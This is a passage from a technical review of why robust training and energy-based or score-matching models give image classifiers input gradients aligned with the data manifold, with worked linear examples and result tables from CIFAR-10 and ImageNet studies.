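The two penalties add up like this because the tangent and normal parts of the gradient are perpendicular. The network's output has to change between classes along the manifold, so shrinking the tangent part raises the loss $L$. No training image lies in a normal direction, so the normal part can shrink to zero without raising $L$.

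A linear model with two pixels shows how unequal the effect is. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, let all pictures lie on the $x_1$ axis with mean zero and variance 1, and let the target be $y=x_1$. Without a penalty, $w_2$ keeps whatever value it had at initialization. The input gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so a gradient penalty is a penalty on the weights, and the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2=(w_1-1)^2+\lambda w_1^2+\lambda w_2^2.$$

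The minimum is at $w_1=1/(1+\lambda)$ and $w_2=0$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are $(0.91,\,0)$ and the mean squared error is 0.008. This small penalty removes the normal weight completely and reduces the tangent weight by about a tenth. With $\lambda=10$ the weights are $(0.09,\,0)$ and the error is 0.83, nearly as bad as the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

The other robust methods do the same in this model. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both pixels makes the expected error exactly the expression above with $\lambda=\sigma^2$. An attacker who can move the picture by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\epsilon\|w\|$. For any given $w_1$, this shift is smallest when $w_2=0$.

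Noise has to leave the manifold to align the gradient. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, project the noise onto the tangent space before adding it, or let it move along the manifold. They report better generalisation on highly curved manifolds. In the linear model, though, tangent noise adds only $\sigma^2w_1^2$ to the objective and leaves $w_2$ at its initial value, so it would not align the gradient.

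Srinivas and colleagues also extend the linear case to any number of pixels. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the weights is zero, which gives

$$w=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,x\big].$$

The weight vector is a weighted sum of training pictures. If all pictures lie in a flat subspace through the origin, the weights lie in it too, and the model doesn't respond to perpendicular perturbations of any size. This fails when the data curve, because pictures on a circle, for example, span the whole plane. If the target on the unit circle is $y=x_1$, the penalised weights point along $(1,0)$, which is perpendicular to the circle at the picture $(1,0)$.

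A more flexible function can avoid this. Srinivas and colleagues assume that a model splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part which the objective can adjust separately. We can prove this if the function is unrestricted. Near the manifold, we can replace any $f$ by $\tilde f(x)=f(\Pi(x))$, where $\Pi(x)$ is again the nearest point on the manifold. The two functions agree on all the data, so the loss is the same. At a point on the manifold, the gradient of $\tilde f$ is $Pg$, the tangent part of the old gradient, so the penalty is lower by $\lambda\|g-Pg\|^2$. Hence a function whose gradient at the data has a component normal to the manifold cannot minimise the objective.

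A similar replacement works for adversarial training if the manifold is flat. Every input the attacker can reach then projects to a point on the manifold that the attacker can also reach, so the worst-case loss of $\tilde f$ is never higher than that of $f$. This argument is weaker when the manifold is curved, because projecting can lengthen a step, and when the attack is large enough to reach a different part of the manifold.

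These arguments concern the best possible function, but a real network may be unable to represent $\tilde f$, or gradient descent may not find it. The average tangent fraction of 0.68 on digits with a known manifold suggests that one or the other happens in practice.

### Turning up the penalty

If the account by Srinivas and colleagues is right, a weak penalty should reduce only sensitivity normal to the data manifold, and a stronger one should also reduce tangent sensitivity and accuracy. They tested this by training ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, noise, a gradient penalty, or a smoothness penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\|^2$, which compares the outputs with and without noise. They varied each method's strength from almost nothing to far too much, and they report averages over 10 random seeds.

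At each image, they used the 128-dimensional tangent space from their autoencoder to compare how much tangent and normal perturbations of the same length changed the class probabilities.

| Regime | Response to normal perturbations | Response to tangent perturbations | Accuracy | Similarity of gradients to a diffusion model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Falling, but still the larger | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
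| Bayes-aligned | The smaller of the two | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Small | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

The pattern held across the training methods, and the tangent response and the accuracy fell together, as predicted. This is the best evidence for the argument. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) also concludes that adversarial training focuses on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold adversarial examples.

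However, a network's gradient needs little alignment with the manifold to cross from the weak to the Bayes-aligned regime. For small perturbations of equal length, the normal and tangent responses are equal when the tangent fraction is that of a random direction, here $\sqrt{128/3072}\approx0.20$. A network that has just crossed the boundary can still have 96 per cent of its gradient's squared length off the manifold.

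The name "Bayes-aligned" also overstates what the experiment measured, because Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with a diffusion model's score, not with a Bayes-optimal classifier. They found that at intermediate strengths of robust training, accuracy was still high and the gradients looked most like the score.

On ImageNet they measured only this resemblance and did not separate normal from tangent responses. They used existing adversarially trained networks for full-size images and trained their own for $64\times64$ images. The resemblance grew with the strength of training for both image sizes. On the small images they also tested the excessive regime, where both the resemblance and the accuracy declined.

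The linear model doesn't predict that decline. Its gradient has a tangent fraction of 1 at both $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$, even though its predictions are useless by $\lambda=10$. Perhaps over-penalised networks keep only coarse tangent directions, which resemble a score less, but the resemblance measure cannot distinguish this from a gradient that has turned away from the manifold again.

Networks can have perceptually aligned gradients with much less robustness than the strongest training provides. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a small permitted perturbation is enough to produce them. The resulting networks are not very robust, but their test accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary networks. This fits the regimes described by Srinivas and colleagues, in which the part of the gradient normal to the data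 manifold is the part that can be removed with the least loss of accuracy.

### Smoothing without training

SmoothGrad also raises the tangent fraction on some datasets, although it leaves the network as it is. Its map is the gradient of the smoothed logit, because the distribution of the noise does not depend on $x$ and we can exchange the derivative and the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_xz_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[z_c(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

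Swapping the gradient and the noise average is exact for logits. For the log-probability of a smoothed classifier, the average is inside the logarithm, and Kaur and colleagues could only get a biased estimate of the gradient. They used logits for their main images, and these also looked better than the log-probability images.

Smoothing removes the parts of a function that fluctuate quickly and leaves constant slopes unchanged. Suppose the data lie on the $x_1$ axis and $f(x)=x_1+0.1\sin(50x_2)$. The gradient at the origin is $(1,5)$, with a tangent fraction of 0.20. Smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a sine of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. For $\sigma=0.1$ and $\omega=50$ the factor is $e^{-12.5}$, about four millionths, so the smoothed gradient is $(1,0)$ to four decimal places. If $5x_2$ replaces the sine term, the gradient is again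 $(1,5)$, but smoothing leaves it unchanged.

How much SmoothGrad helps therefore depends on how much of the normal part fluctuates. Bordt and colleagues plot SmoothGrad's tangent fractions without listing the averages. They state that it beat the plain gradient on every dataset, but when discussing the enlarged digits they say that it did not on the small digits. They repeated the small-digit experiment ten times with new autoencoders, data and classifiers. The ranking of the explanation methods was the same in nine runs, and in the other no method improved on the plain gradient.

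Randomized smoothing uses the same average for prediction. Its guarantee comes from a limit on slopes, which Kaur and colleagues restate. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the smoothed probability of a class, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the function that turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the base network is. If its slope along the manifold is $a$, its normal slope can be at most

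$$\sqrt{1/\sigma^2-a^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ the gradient norm can be at most 2, so if the tangent slope is 1.9, the normal slope can be at most 0.62. A smoothed classifier whose output must change quickly along the manifold therefore can't also be steep across it.

The limit matters only where classes are close together. For $\hat p$ to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(\hat p)$ has to rise by 2.56, which takes a distance of at least $2.56\,\sigma$, or 1.28 with $\sigma=0.5$. If the nearest image of another class is much further away, the tangent slope can be small, and the limit still allows a large normal slope. Smoothing a finished network does not guarantee that this normal part disappears, so training on noisy images has to remove it.

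### When normal directions carry information

So far the normal directions have been useless for predicting the label. If they are useful, the loss opposes the penalty there too. Suppose $x_2$ now varies a little, independently of $x_1$, with standard deviation 0.1, and the target is $y=x_1+10x_2$. Both pixels contribute equally to the target, but the data are ten times thinner across the axis than along it. The objective becomes

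$$(w_1-1)^2+0.01\,(w_2-10)^2+\lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

Without a penalty, the weights are $(1,10)$, the predictions are perfect, and the tangent fraction relative to the axis is 0.10. With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are $(0.91,\,0.91)$ and the tangent fraction is 0.71. The penalty turned the gradient toward the data by removing most of the second pixel's contribution, which was correct, and this raised the mean squared error from 0 to 0.83. The penalty shrinks the weights most in the directions where the data vary least, whether or not those directions are informative.

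*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that this case matters for classification. If two classes overlap along the manifold and only a thin direction separates them, the optimal classifier has to use that direction. The paper attributes the brittleness of networks to slow learning. The optimal boundary in its example is robust, but the network has not yet converged to it in the thin direction. On this account, a network would need longer or better optimisation, and a penalty would pull it away from the optimum.

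Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem that has no normal directions, and robust training still changes which pixels the classifier relies on. One pixel agrees with the label ($\pm1$) 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other $d$ pixels, the weak ones, equals the label times $\eta$, plus noise of variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average of the weak pixels has mean $\pm0.03$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label in 99.9 per cent of cases. An attacker who shifts every weak pixel by 0.06 reverses the sign of the mean, and the accuracy falls to 0.1 per cent.

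For a linear classifier with a margin loss, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces this kind of brittle classifier. Adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong pixel alone, so it is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Its gradient looks cleaner because it has moved from thousands of pixels to one. But the data in this example vary in every direction, so there is no manifold for the gradient to turn toward. On real photographs, robust training probably both concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels and turns it toward the manifold, and a gradient map doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

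This account is harder to apply when the classes lie on separate manifolds. If the two classes are again on the parallel lines $x_2=+1$ and $x_2=-1$, a linear model that predicts the label has weights $(0,\,1/(1+\lambda))$. Its gradient is perpendicular to both lines at every penalty strength, and so is the ideal classifier's. A more flexible model could be flat near each line and steep halfway between them, but its gradient at the data would then be zero and have no direction. So the argument explains tangent gradients only if the classes share a manifold. The digits of Bordt and colleagues share one by construction, which may partly explain why adversarial training aligned their gradients so well.

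### What later work adds

Srinivas and colleagues call their evidence empirical and say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training makes networks robust off the manifold. They expect that simplifying assumptions about the kind of model could make their argument precise.

One difficulty is whether training can reach the function the argument favours. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the gradient of the loss on clean ImageNet photographs only. This is close to the setting of the argument, because the penalty is never computed on a picture off the manifold. They used a Swin transformer, which has smooth activation functions, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing changes of up to $4/255$ of the pixel range.

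| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |

The penalised network's gradients looked like the input image, concentrated mostly on edges, and resembled those of the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not estimate the data manifold, so these similarities in appearance do not show whether the gradients follow it.

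The method failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose clean accuracy collapsed while its robustness barely improved. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function made it work. A ReLU network's gradient changes in jumps, and the derivatives used in training don't capture those jumps. Srinivas and colleagues got the penalty to work with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but when the penalty was strong, they had to reduce the learning rate as they increased it. So how far the gradient turns also depends on the network and the optimiser, which an argument about the ideal function leaves out.

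Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study the case where there are too few training images to trace out a manifold. Near a training image $x$, they write the logits as $f(x)=Jx+b$, where each row of the matrix $J$ is the input gradient of one logit and $b$ is an offset. They limit $\|J\|_F^2+\|b\|^2$ at every training image, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. They prove that, for any convex, non-negative and differentiable loss, the classifier that minimises the loss under this limit has $J=c\,x^\top$ for some vector $c$, so the gradient of every logit is a multiple of the image itself.

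The cheapest way to produce given logits $v$ at a single image shows why. We need $Jx+b=v$ with the smallest possible total size. Any part of a row of $J$ perpendicular to $x$ adds to the size without changing $Jx$, so each row must point along $x$. Working out the best split between $J$ and $b$ gives

$$J=\frac{v\,x^\top}{1+\|x\|^2},\qquad b=\frac{v}{1+\|x\|^2}.$$

Walker and colleagues call this "normal alignment", although the direction is that of the data point, which for photographs is roughly tangent to the manifold. They also prove that such a classifier is as robust as possible near each training image, among classifiers whose offsets are limited relative to their gradients. Without that limit, $J=0$ and $b=v$ would fit the labels with zero gradient, and no perturbation would change the answer.

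In both this result and the replacement $f(\Pi(x))$, the gradient is the smallest one compatible with the labels, but what the labels determine depends on how close together the images are. If the images are dense, the outputs at neighbouring images determine the slope in every tangent direction, so the smallest gradient is the tangent part. If an image has no close neighbours, the labels determine only the output at that image, so the smallest gradient points in the direction of the image itself.

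CIFAR-10 may be closer to the sparse case than its 50,000 training images suggest. Estimates of its intrinsic dimension go up to 26, and with 26 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours would take $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as many images. Walker and colleagues find that the gradients of networks trained on part of MNIST align less with the images when data augmentation supplies more variations of each one. Among robust networks trained on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, larger networks have gradients that align more with the image.

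A gradient of this kind would look like a photograph and could have a high tangent fraction, but it would contain little information about the decision. At any given image, the gradients of all the logits would show the same picture, background included, and differ only in sign and strength. The edge-like maps of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues are clearly not plain copies of the image, so real robust networks don't behave exactly like this.

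For dense data, the closest thing to a proof for actual training is the 2026 analysis of very wide two-layer networks. It shows that adversarial training with a vanishing perturbation selects, among Bayes classifiers, one that balances small gradients against low complexity. This supports the idea that training fits the labels first and uses the remaining freedom to shrink the gradient. But because complexity also matters, the selected classifier need not have the smallest gradient, so some of the gradient's normal component may remain. Nobody has yet proved that robust training makes the gradient tangent for a deep network on a curved manifold.

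## Do energy-based and score-matching models have aligned gradients?

Robust training limits how much a classifier's output changes, regardless of how common the image is. The same architecture can also learn how common each image is, because a classifier's logits already define a density over images.

### The density in a classifier's logits

Grathwohl and colleagues treat the negative of a class's logit as the energy of the picture and the label together, and derive the energy of the picture alone by adding over the classes:

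$$E(x,y)=-z_y(x),\qquad p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}.$$

Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$ cancels the constant $Z$ and leaves the ordinary softmax. Neither $Z$ nor the class frequency $p(y)$ depends on the image $x$, so the input gradient of a logit is the score of its class under the density that the network defines, $\nabla_x z_y(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$.

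In the two-pixel example, both logits equal 1 at the mid-grey picture, so $E(x,y)=-1$ and $E(x)=-\log(2e)\approx-1.69$. Raising both logits by 3 at this picture only would make it about 20 times as probable relative to all others, but leave its class probabilities at one half. Standard training depends only on the class probabilities, so it does not directly favour a realistic density.

In practice the density is not realistic. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, added random noise to CIFAR-100 images and found that an ordinary classifier's density was higher at the noisy images than at the real ones. Beadini and Masi, in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found something similar for adversarial examples. They attacked an ordinary classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of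 ImageNet, using untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, and changed each pixel by at most $8/255$. The adversarial images had much lower energy $E(x)$ than the natural ones, and the energy fell further as the attack took more steps.

The cross-entropy loss explains this, because it is a difference of the two energies:

$$L(x,y)=E(x,y)-E(x).$$

An attacker can raise the loss by raising $E(x,y)$ or by lowering $E(x)$. Suppose the logits of the right and wrong classes are 5 and 0, and an attack changes them to 3 and 12. The joint energy $E(x,y)$ rises from $-5$ to $-3$, while $E(x)$ falls from about $-5$ to $-12$. The attacked image is now far more probable under the network's density because the logit of the wrong class is so high. So the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers are the scores of a density that can be higher off the data manifold than on it.

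### Training the density as well

Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on both parts of the joint likelihood, $\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$, and called the result a Joint Energy-based Model, or JEM. The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second part contains the unknown constant $Z$, but its derivative with respect to the weights $\theta$ does not require computing $Z$:

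$$\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\Big[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\Big]-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}.$$

A training step lowers the energy of a real image $x$ and raises the energy of images $x'$ sampled from the model. The two effects balance when the model's images have the same distribution as the real ones.

To draw pictures from the model, they used Langevin dynamics, which starts from noise and repeatedly takes a step along the input gradient of the energy with some fresh noise added:

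$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_xE(x_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\alpha I).$$

With enough sufficiently small steps, Langevin sampling produces pictures that follow the model's density. This is too slow for training, because each step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier. JEM took 20 steps per update and usually continued from one of 10,000 stored pictures instead of starting again. Its step size of $\alpha=2$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, on pixel values between $-1$ and 1. JEM used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the procedure was closer to descending the energy than to sampling.

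On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 95.8 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. The images JEM generated had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 38.4, against 25.5 for a generative network of the time.

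JEM's gradients also became more recognisable. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the image until each classifier gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary classifier's image was still unstructured noise, the adversarially trained classifier's had some structure but looked unrealistic, and JEM's showed parts of a car. This is evidence of perceptual alignment, but they did not measure tangent fractions.

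JEM's training regularly diverged. It is stable only while real and generated pictures have energies in the same range. Occasionally a stored picture had a higher energy than fresh noise, and it then contributed orders of magnitude more to the weight update than the other pictures did. Clipping the gradients or the energies either failed to solve this or damaged the results. Grathwohl and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate, doubled the number of Langevin steps or restarted from a saved network with a different random seed.

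The learned density also had oddities that accuracy and image quality do not reveal. The 100 generated pictures with the highest density were all cars. Among the pictures stored during training, those whose sampling had started recently were almost always frogs and old ones were almost always cars, which would not happen if the sampler had converged.

### Does a better density produce better gradients?

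Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers have any structure when the loss constrains them so little. They hypothesised that the density implied by the logits happens to resemble the true density of each class, and that the gradients look more meaningful as the resemblance increases.

To test this, they added a score-matching penalty to ordinary training. Score matching makes the model's score close to the true score without knowing the true one. Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that the mean squared difference between the two scores equals, up to a constant and a factor of one half,

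$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density, and the second term is a gradient penalty. In one dimension, let the data have mean zero and variance $v$, and let the model's log-density be $-\tfrac12ax^2$ plus a constant. The objective is then $-a+\tfrac12a^2v$, which is smallest at the correct value, $a=1/v$.

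Srinivas and Fleuret used the logit of the correct class as the log-density. Second derivatives are expensive to compute for a deep network, so they estimated their sum from how much the logit changes on average when noise is added to the picture:

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2z_y(x)\approx\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[z_y(x+\varepsilon)-z_y(x)\big].$$

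This takes only one extra forward pass. Score matching then rewards a network whose logit falls when noise is added to the input. The experiments also include a network trained with the opposite incentive, "anti-score-matching", and a third trained with only a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient.

To judge the densities, they generated images by following each network's logit gradient from random inputs, then counted how many a separately trained classifier assigned to the intended class.

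| Training of the ResNet-18 | Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks looked much more like the objects, and those from the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradient map to pick the least important pixels of an image, replaced these with the image's average colour, and had the ordinary network classify the result. Its accuracy stayed higher when the maps came from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than when they came from the ordinary network.

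The gradient penalty did better than score matching on the generation test, although it is not designed to match a density. This result is a problem for the hypothesis. Srinivas and Fleuret call it surprising and suggest that penalised networks may model the density implicitly. A simpler reading is that the size of the gradient matters more than the density. Score matching includes a gradient penalty as its second term, and anti-score-matching makes the logit rise under noise, which probably produces rough gradients whatever the density of the data. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of a better density model from that of a smoother function.

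The one-dimensional example shows how differently the two penalties should behave near a thin manifold. Let the data have standard deviation 1 along the manifold and 0.1 across it. Perfect score matching gives $a=1$ along it and $a=100$ across it, so at the point $(0.5,\,0.05)$ the logit's gradient is $(-0.5,\,-5)$ and its tangent fraction is 0.1. A gradient penalty alone is smallest at $a=0$ in both directions. If the networks had learned the class densities, the score-matched network's gradients should have pointed mostly off the manifold, at least at slightly noisy images, but nobody has measured whether they did.

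If the data have no spread in some direction, $v=0$ and the objective is $-a$, which falls without limit as $a$ grows. Srinivas and Fleuret encountered this instability in practice. They attribute it to the network placing a spike of density on each training image, and they prevented it by penalising the square of the estimated second derivatives.

### How adversarial training shapes the energy

Adversarial training also changes the density, though its objective has no density term. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, tracked the joint energy $E(x,y)$ while training a network on CIFAR-10. At each step, the attack found a nearby picture with higher joint energy, and the weight update then lowered the energy there. Repeated over many pictures, this leaves a flat region of low energy around the real data. Energy-based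 training reaches a similar result by finding low-energy pictures and raising their energy.

The energy of the picture alone, $E(x)$, behaved differently. Its change after a weight update fluctuated around zero. Why this happens is easy to see if we imagine that the update moves the logits directly, by a small step $\eta$ down the gradient of the loss. With two classes and probability $p$ for the correct one, the correct logit rises by $\eta(1-p)$ and the other falls by the same amount, so

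$$\Delta E(x,y)=-\eta(1-p),\qquad \Delta E(x)=-\eta(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Adversarial training always lowers the joint energy of a picture and its label. It lowers the energy of the picture alone, which reflects how probable the picture is overall, only if the network already classifies the attacked picture correctly. Otherwise, it raises that energy.

Zhu and colleagues synthesized better images from the same robust classifier when they followed the gradient of $E(x,y)$ alone, which is the logit gradient, instead of the loss gradient. The loss gradient is the gradient of $E(x,y)-E(x)$, and the $E(x)$ term adds noise unrelated to the label.

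They also trained networks on noisy images without attacks. At a noise strength of $8/255$ the generated objects were hard to recognise, but at $24/255$ cars, birds and ships were recognisable. They attribute the need for more noise to random directions being an inefficient way to find high-energy images. Kaur and colleagues also found that the quality of synthesised images depends on the amount of noise in training.

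Mirza and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reconcile this account with the low energies of adversarial examples. They found that untargeted attacks raise the joint energy but lower the energy of the image. They also found that the most robust networks have a smoother $E(x)$ around natural images, and that the energies of clean and attacked images diverge when a network overfits to its training attacks.

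### Image synthesis by gradient following

Santurkar and colleagues also used their 2019 synthesis procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs and to sharpen small ones, but the images it generated were far from realistic. Energy-based classifiers like JEM were unstable, which limited them to small pictures.

Dual Adversarial Training, the method of Yin and colleagues, removes much of that instability. One part of its loss is ordinary adversarial training of the classifier. The other part trains the network to tell real pictures from generated ones, using $D(x)=1/(1+e^{E(x)})$ as the probability that a picture is real:

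$$-\log D(x_{\text{real}})-\log\big(1-D(x_{\text{gen}})\big).$$

The method generates each picture by taking a photograph from an unrelated collection, picking a class at random, and following the gradient of that class's logit for a set number of steps, with no limit on the total change. The weight update has the same form as JEM's, except that each generated picture's contribution is multiplied by $D(x)$. A picture with energy 10, the kind that made JEM diverge, therefore has about 0.00005 times the weight it would have in JEM. Yin and colleagues ran the method with five random seeds on each of three datasets, and no run diverged.

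The attacks on the classifier also help stabilize training. In an ImageNet test without them, the squared length of the correct logit's gradient grew by orders of magnitude during training. Learning an energy with this method therefore seems to require restraining gradients as robust training does.

The ImageNet experiments at $256\times256$ pixels started from classifiers that others had adversarially trained. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of length up to 3.

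| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Dual adversarial | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| WRN-50-4 | Adversarial | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.3 |
| WRN-50-4 | Dual adversarial | 64.5% | 45.8% | 6.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Dual adversarial | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

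The best distance, 3.29, is about equal to that of VAR-d16 (3.30), a generator that builds images in successive stages, and better than those of two well-known diffusion models, ADM (4.59) and LDM (3.60). Larger specialised generators do better, and the best in the comparison reaches 1.73.

The jump in robustness for ConvNeXt-L is misleading, because the original network was trained against a different attack, which limits the change to each pixel. Against that attack, the original network reached 59.4 per cent and a dual version trained for it reached 57.9 per cent, so the second objective slightly reduced robustness. This dual version had a distance of 4.11, but its images contained grainy, scattered bright pixels, which barely affect the distance. The type of attack used in training affects how the gradients look even when the images score well.

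### Good samples without a learned density

Yin and colleagues prove that a classifier trained with their objective does not learn the density of photographs, even if it can generate such images. They assume that the network can represent any function, that the data are unlimited and that gradient following always finds the lowest energy. At the optimum, $E(x)=0$ for every picture in the support of the data, the set of pictures that can occur, and $E(x)\ge0$ everywhere else. The energy therefore separates possible pictures from impossible ones but does not depend on how common they are. If nine tenths of the cats in a collection are indoors and one tenth outdoors, both kinds have the same energy.

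On the support, the optimal logits are the true class log-probabilities, $z_y(x)=\log p(y\mid x)$, so the logit gradient along the manifold equals the ideal classifier's gradient. But for photographs whose label is certain, the correct logit is 0 at every real image of the class and never positive anywhere, so each real image is a maximum. The gradient there is zero wherever it exists, so it has no direction to compare with the tangent space. Turning a photograph of something else into a flamingo relies on gradients at points between the starting photograph and the data, and these can be useful whatever the tangent fraction is at real images.

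Trained networks fall short of this optimum, where the class probabilities would be exact. On ImageNet, the dual networks' confidence differed from their accuracy by 15 to 35 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 9 for the adversarially trained networks they started from. Yin and colleagues argue that the limited number of steps makes the procedure behave like a sampler in practice, so that different starting photographs lead to different images.

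This makes the starting photographs part of the generator. For the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a search over the number of steps found that zero was best, so its distance of 44.5 is that of unmodified photographs from the unrelated collection. All of the improvement to 3.3 came from gradients trained by the second objective, but the photographs already had natural textures and layouts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Classifier Can Do More* that a robust classifier by Mirza and colleagues had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 30.74 on CIFAR-10 with one method of choosing starting images and 177.92 with another. The network was the same in both cases, so the distance cannot measure its density alone.

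### Aligning three kinds of energy

Jiang and colleagues compared the joint energies of clean, attacked and generated images. On average, the energy of an attacked image differed from that of its clean original by 10.18 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 5.93 in JEM and 1.46 after adversarial training. JEM, however, brought the energies of generated images closer to those of real ones than adversarial training did. Their method, EB-JDAT, aims to bring the energies of both attacked and generated images close to those of real ones. It adds a term to JEM's objective. An inner search looks for a nearby image with high energy, and the weight update then lowers that energy toward the clean image's. With EB-JDAT, the average difference between attacked and clean images fell to 0.89.

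The CIFAR-10 results below use two versions of the attack. Yin and colleagues limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.5, while Jiang and colleagues limited the change to each pixel.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, total length limited | Robust accuracy, each pixel limited | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4% | 75.7% | not reported | 28.4 |
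| Dual Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 75.8% | not reported | 9.1 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | not reported | 66.3% | 27.4 |

JEM's robustness depends heavily on the attack, and it almost disappears against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. EB-JDAT's 66.3 per cent accuracy under attack exceeds the 63.4 per cent of a method that adds a million images from a diffusion model to adversarial training. EB-JDAT took about 67 hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 1,438 for the other method. The introduction of Jiang and colleagues gives 68.76 per cent for EB-JDAT, but that is the result against a weaker attack. On 100 classes of ImageNet at $64\times64$ pixels, a version of EB-JDAT reached 63.0 per cent accuracy without an attack and 32.4 per cent under attack.

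Their ablation gives better evidence about the energy than the comparison between methods. With only the robust classification loss, the generated images had a distance of 173.53 and training collapsed after 41 passes through the data. Adding the term that pulls down the energy of attacked images reduced the distance to 42.57 and prevented the collapse. Adding JEM's own term, which raises the energy of generated images, lowered it only slightly further, to 39.67. Most of the gain in image quality therefore came from flattening the energy around real images, the effect Zhu and colleagues had identified as the useful one in adversarial training.

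### Diffusion models: good scores, low tangent fractions

Diffusion models learn the score directly, so they should show most clearly whether a well-learned density has gradients tangent to the data manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues found that near a data point, the scores of their trained models had almost no component along the manifold, which suggests that it does not.

A flat example shows how low the tangent fraction should be at each noise level. Let the data be normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ in each of $k$ tangent directions, and add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $d$ directions. In a direction where the noisy data have variance $v$, the score has mean square $1/v$. The tangent part of the score then has mean squared length $k/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ and the normal part $(d-k)/\sigma^2$, which gives

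$$t^2\approx\frac{k}{k+(d-k)\,\dfrac{s^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}}<\frac{k}{d}.$$

At every noise level, the score at a typical noisy picture has a lower tangent fraction than a random direction. With $d=1024$, $k=10$ and $s=1$, the fraction is about 0.07 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.01 for $\sigma=0.1$, compared with 0.10 for a random direction. Yet this score is all a diffusion model needs to generate data. Its low tangent fraction is correct, because the score at low noise mainly serves to remove the noise.

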